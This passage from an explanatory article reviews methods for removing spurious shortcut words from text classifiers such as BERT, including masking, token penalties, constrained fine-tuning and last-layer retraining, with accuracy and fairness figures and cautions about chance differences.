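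The suggestions also help readers of the list. In interviews, all eight participants were confused when they saw only highlighted words, and they often invented explanations with no basis in the classifier's behaviour.

### What removing the shortcuts achieved

Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts in the training texts, the test texts or both. Masking them in training raised accuracy in four of six transfers between datasets, by at most 1.4 percentage points, and lowered it slightly in one. They report no repeated runs, so differences this small could come from the random seed.

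They also report that masking corrected up to 24% of the original classifier's errors on kitchen reviews containing shortcuts. This figure covers only reviews the original classifier got wrong, so any changed prediction looks like an improvement. When they masked words in training, accuracy on all the reviews with shortcuts stayed at 99.15%, so the new classifier must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

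The results for the biographies show why a smaller gap between groups isn't always good news:

| Where they masked gendered words | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.0% | 99.5% | 5.5 |
| Test texts | 92.3% | 96.4% | 4.1 |
| Training texts | 93.3% | 92.4% | 0.9 |
| Both | 94.5% | 99.1% | 4.6 |

Masking only the training texts nearly closed the gap, but mainly by lowering accuracy for women by 7 points.

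Some methods don't require a list of shortcuts. During training, Harkare and colleagues penalise high scores for the top quarter of each text's tokens, which would include "terrible" as well as "Spielberg". On tweets, the hardest transfer, the F1 score fell by 0.244, compared with 0.261 when they chose the tokens at random. With eight runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

Chew and colleagues had more success by limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model. On Amazon reviews containing the planted words "movie" or "book", a classifier with ordinary fine-tuning was 53% accurate, while their best version reached 93%, close to the 96% of a classifier trained on clean data. The planted words always predicted the label in training, so the gains on natural shortcuts may be smaller.

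Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's final layer, on comments chosen so that each flagged pattern occurred equally often with both labels. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups. The lowest of these accuracies rose from 59% to 72%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Using the top ten PMI words instead, all of them insults, raised the lowest accuracy to only 65%. With a different retraining method, the PMI words did better than the flagged patterns, at 69% compared with 66%, so the success of the repair depends on the training method as well as the list.
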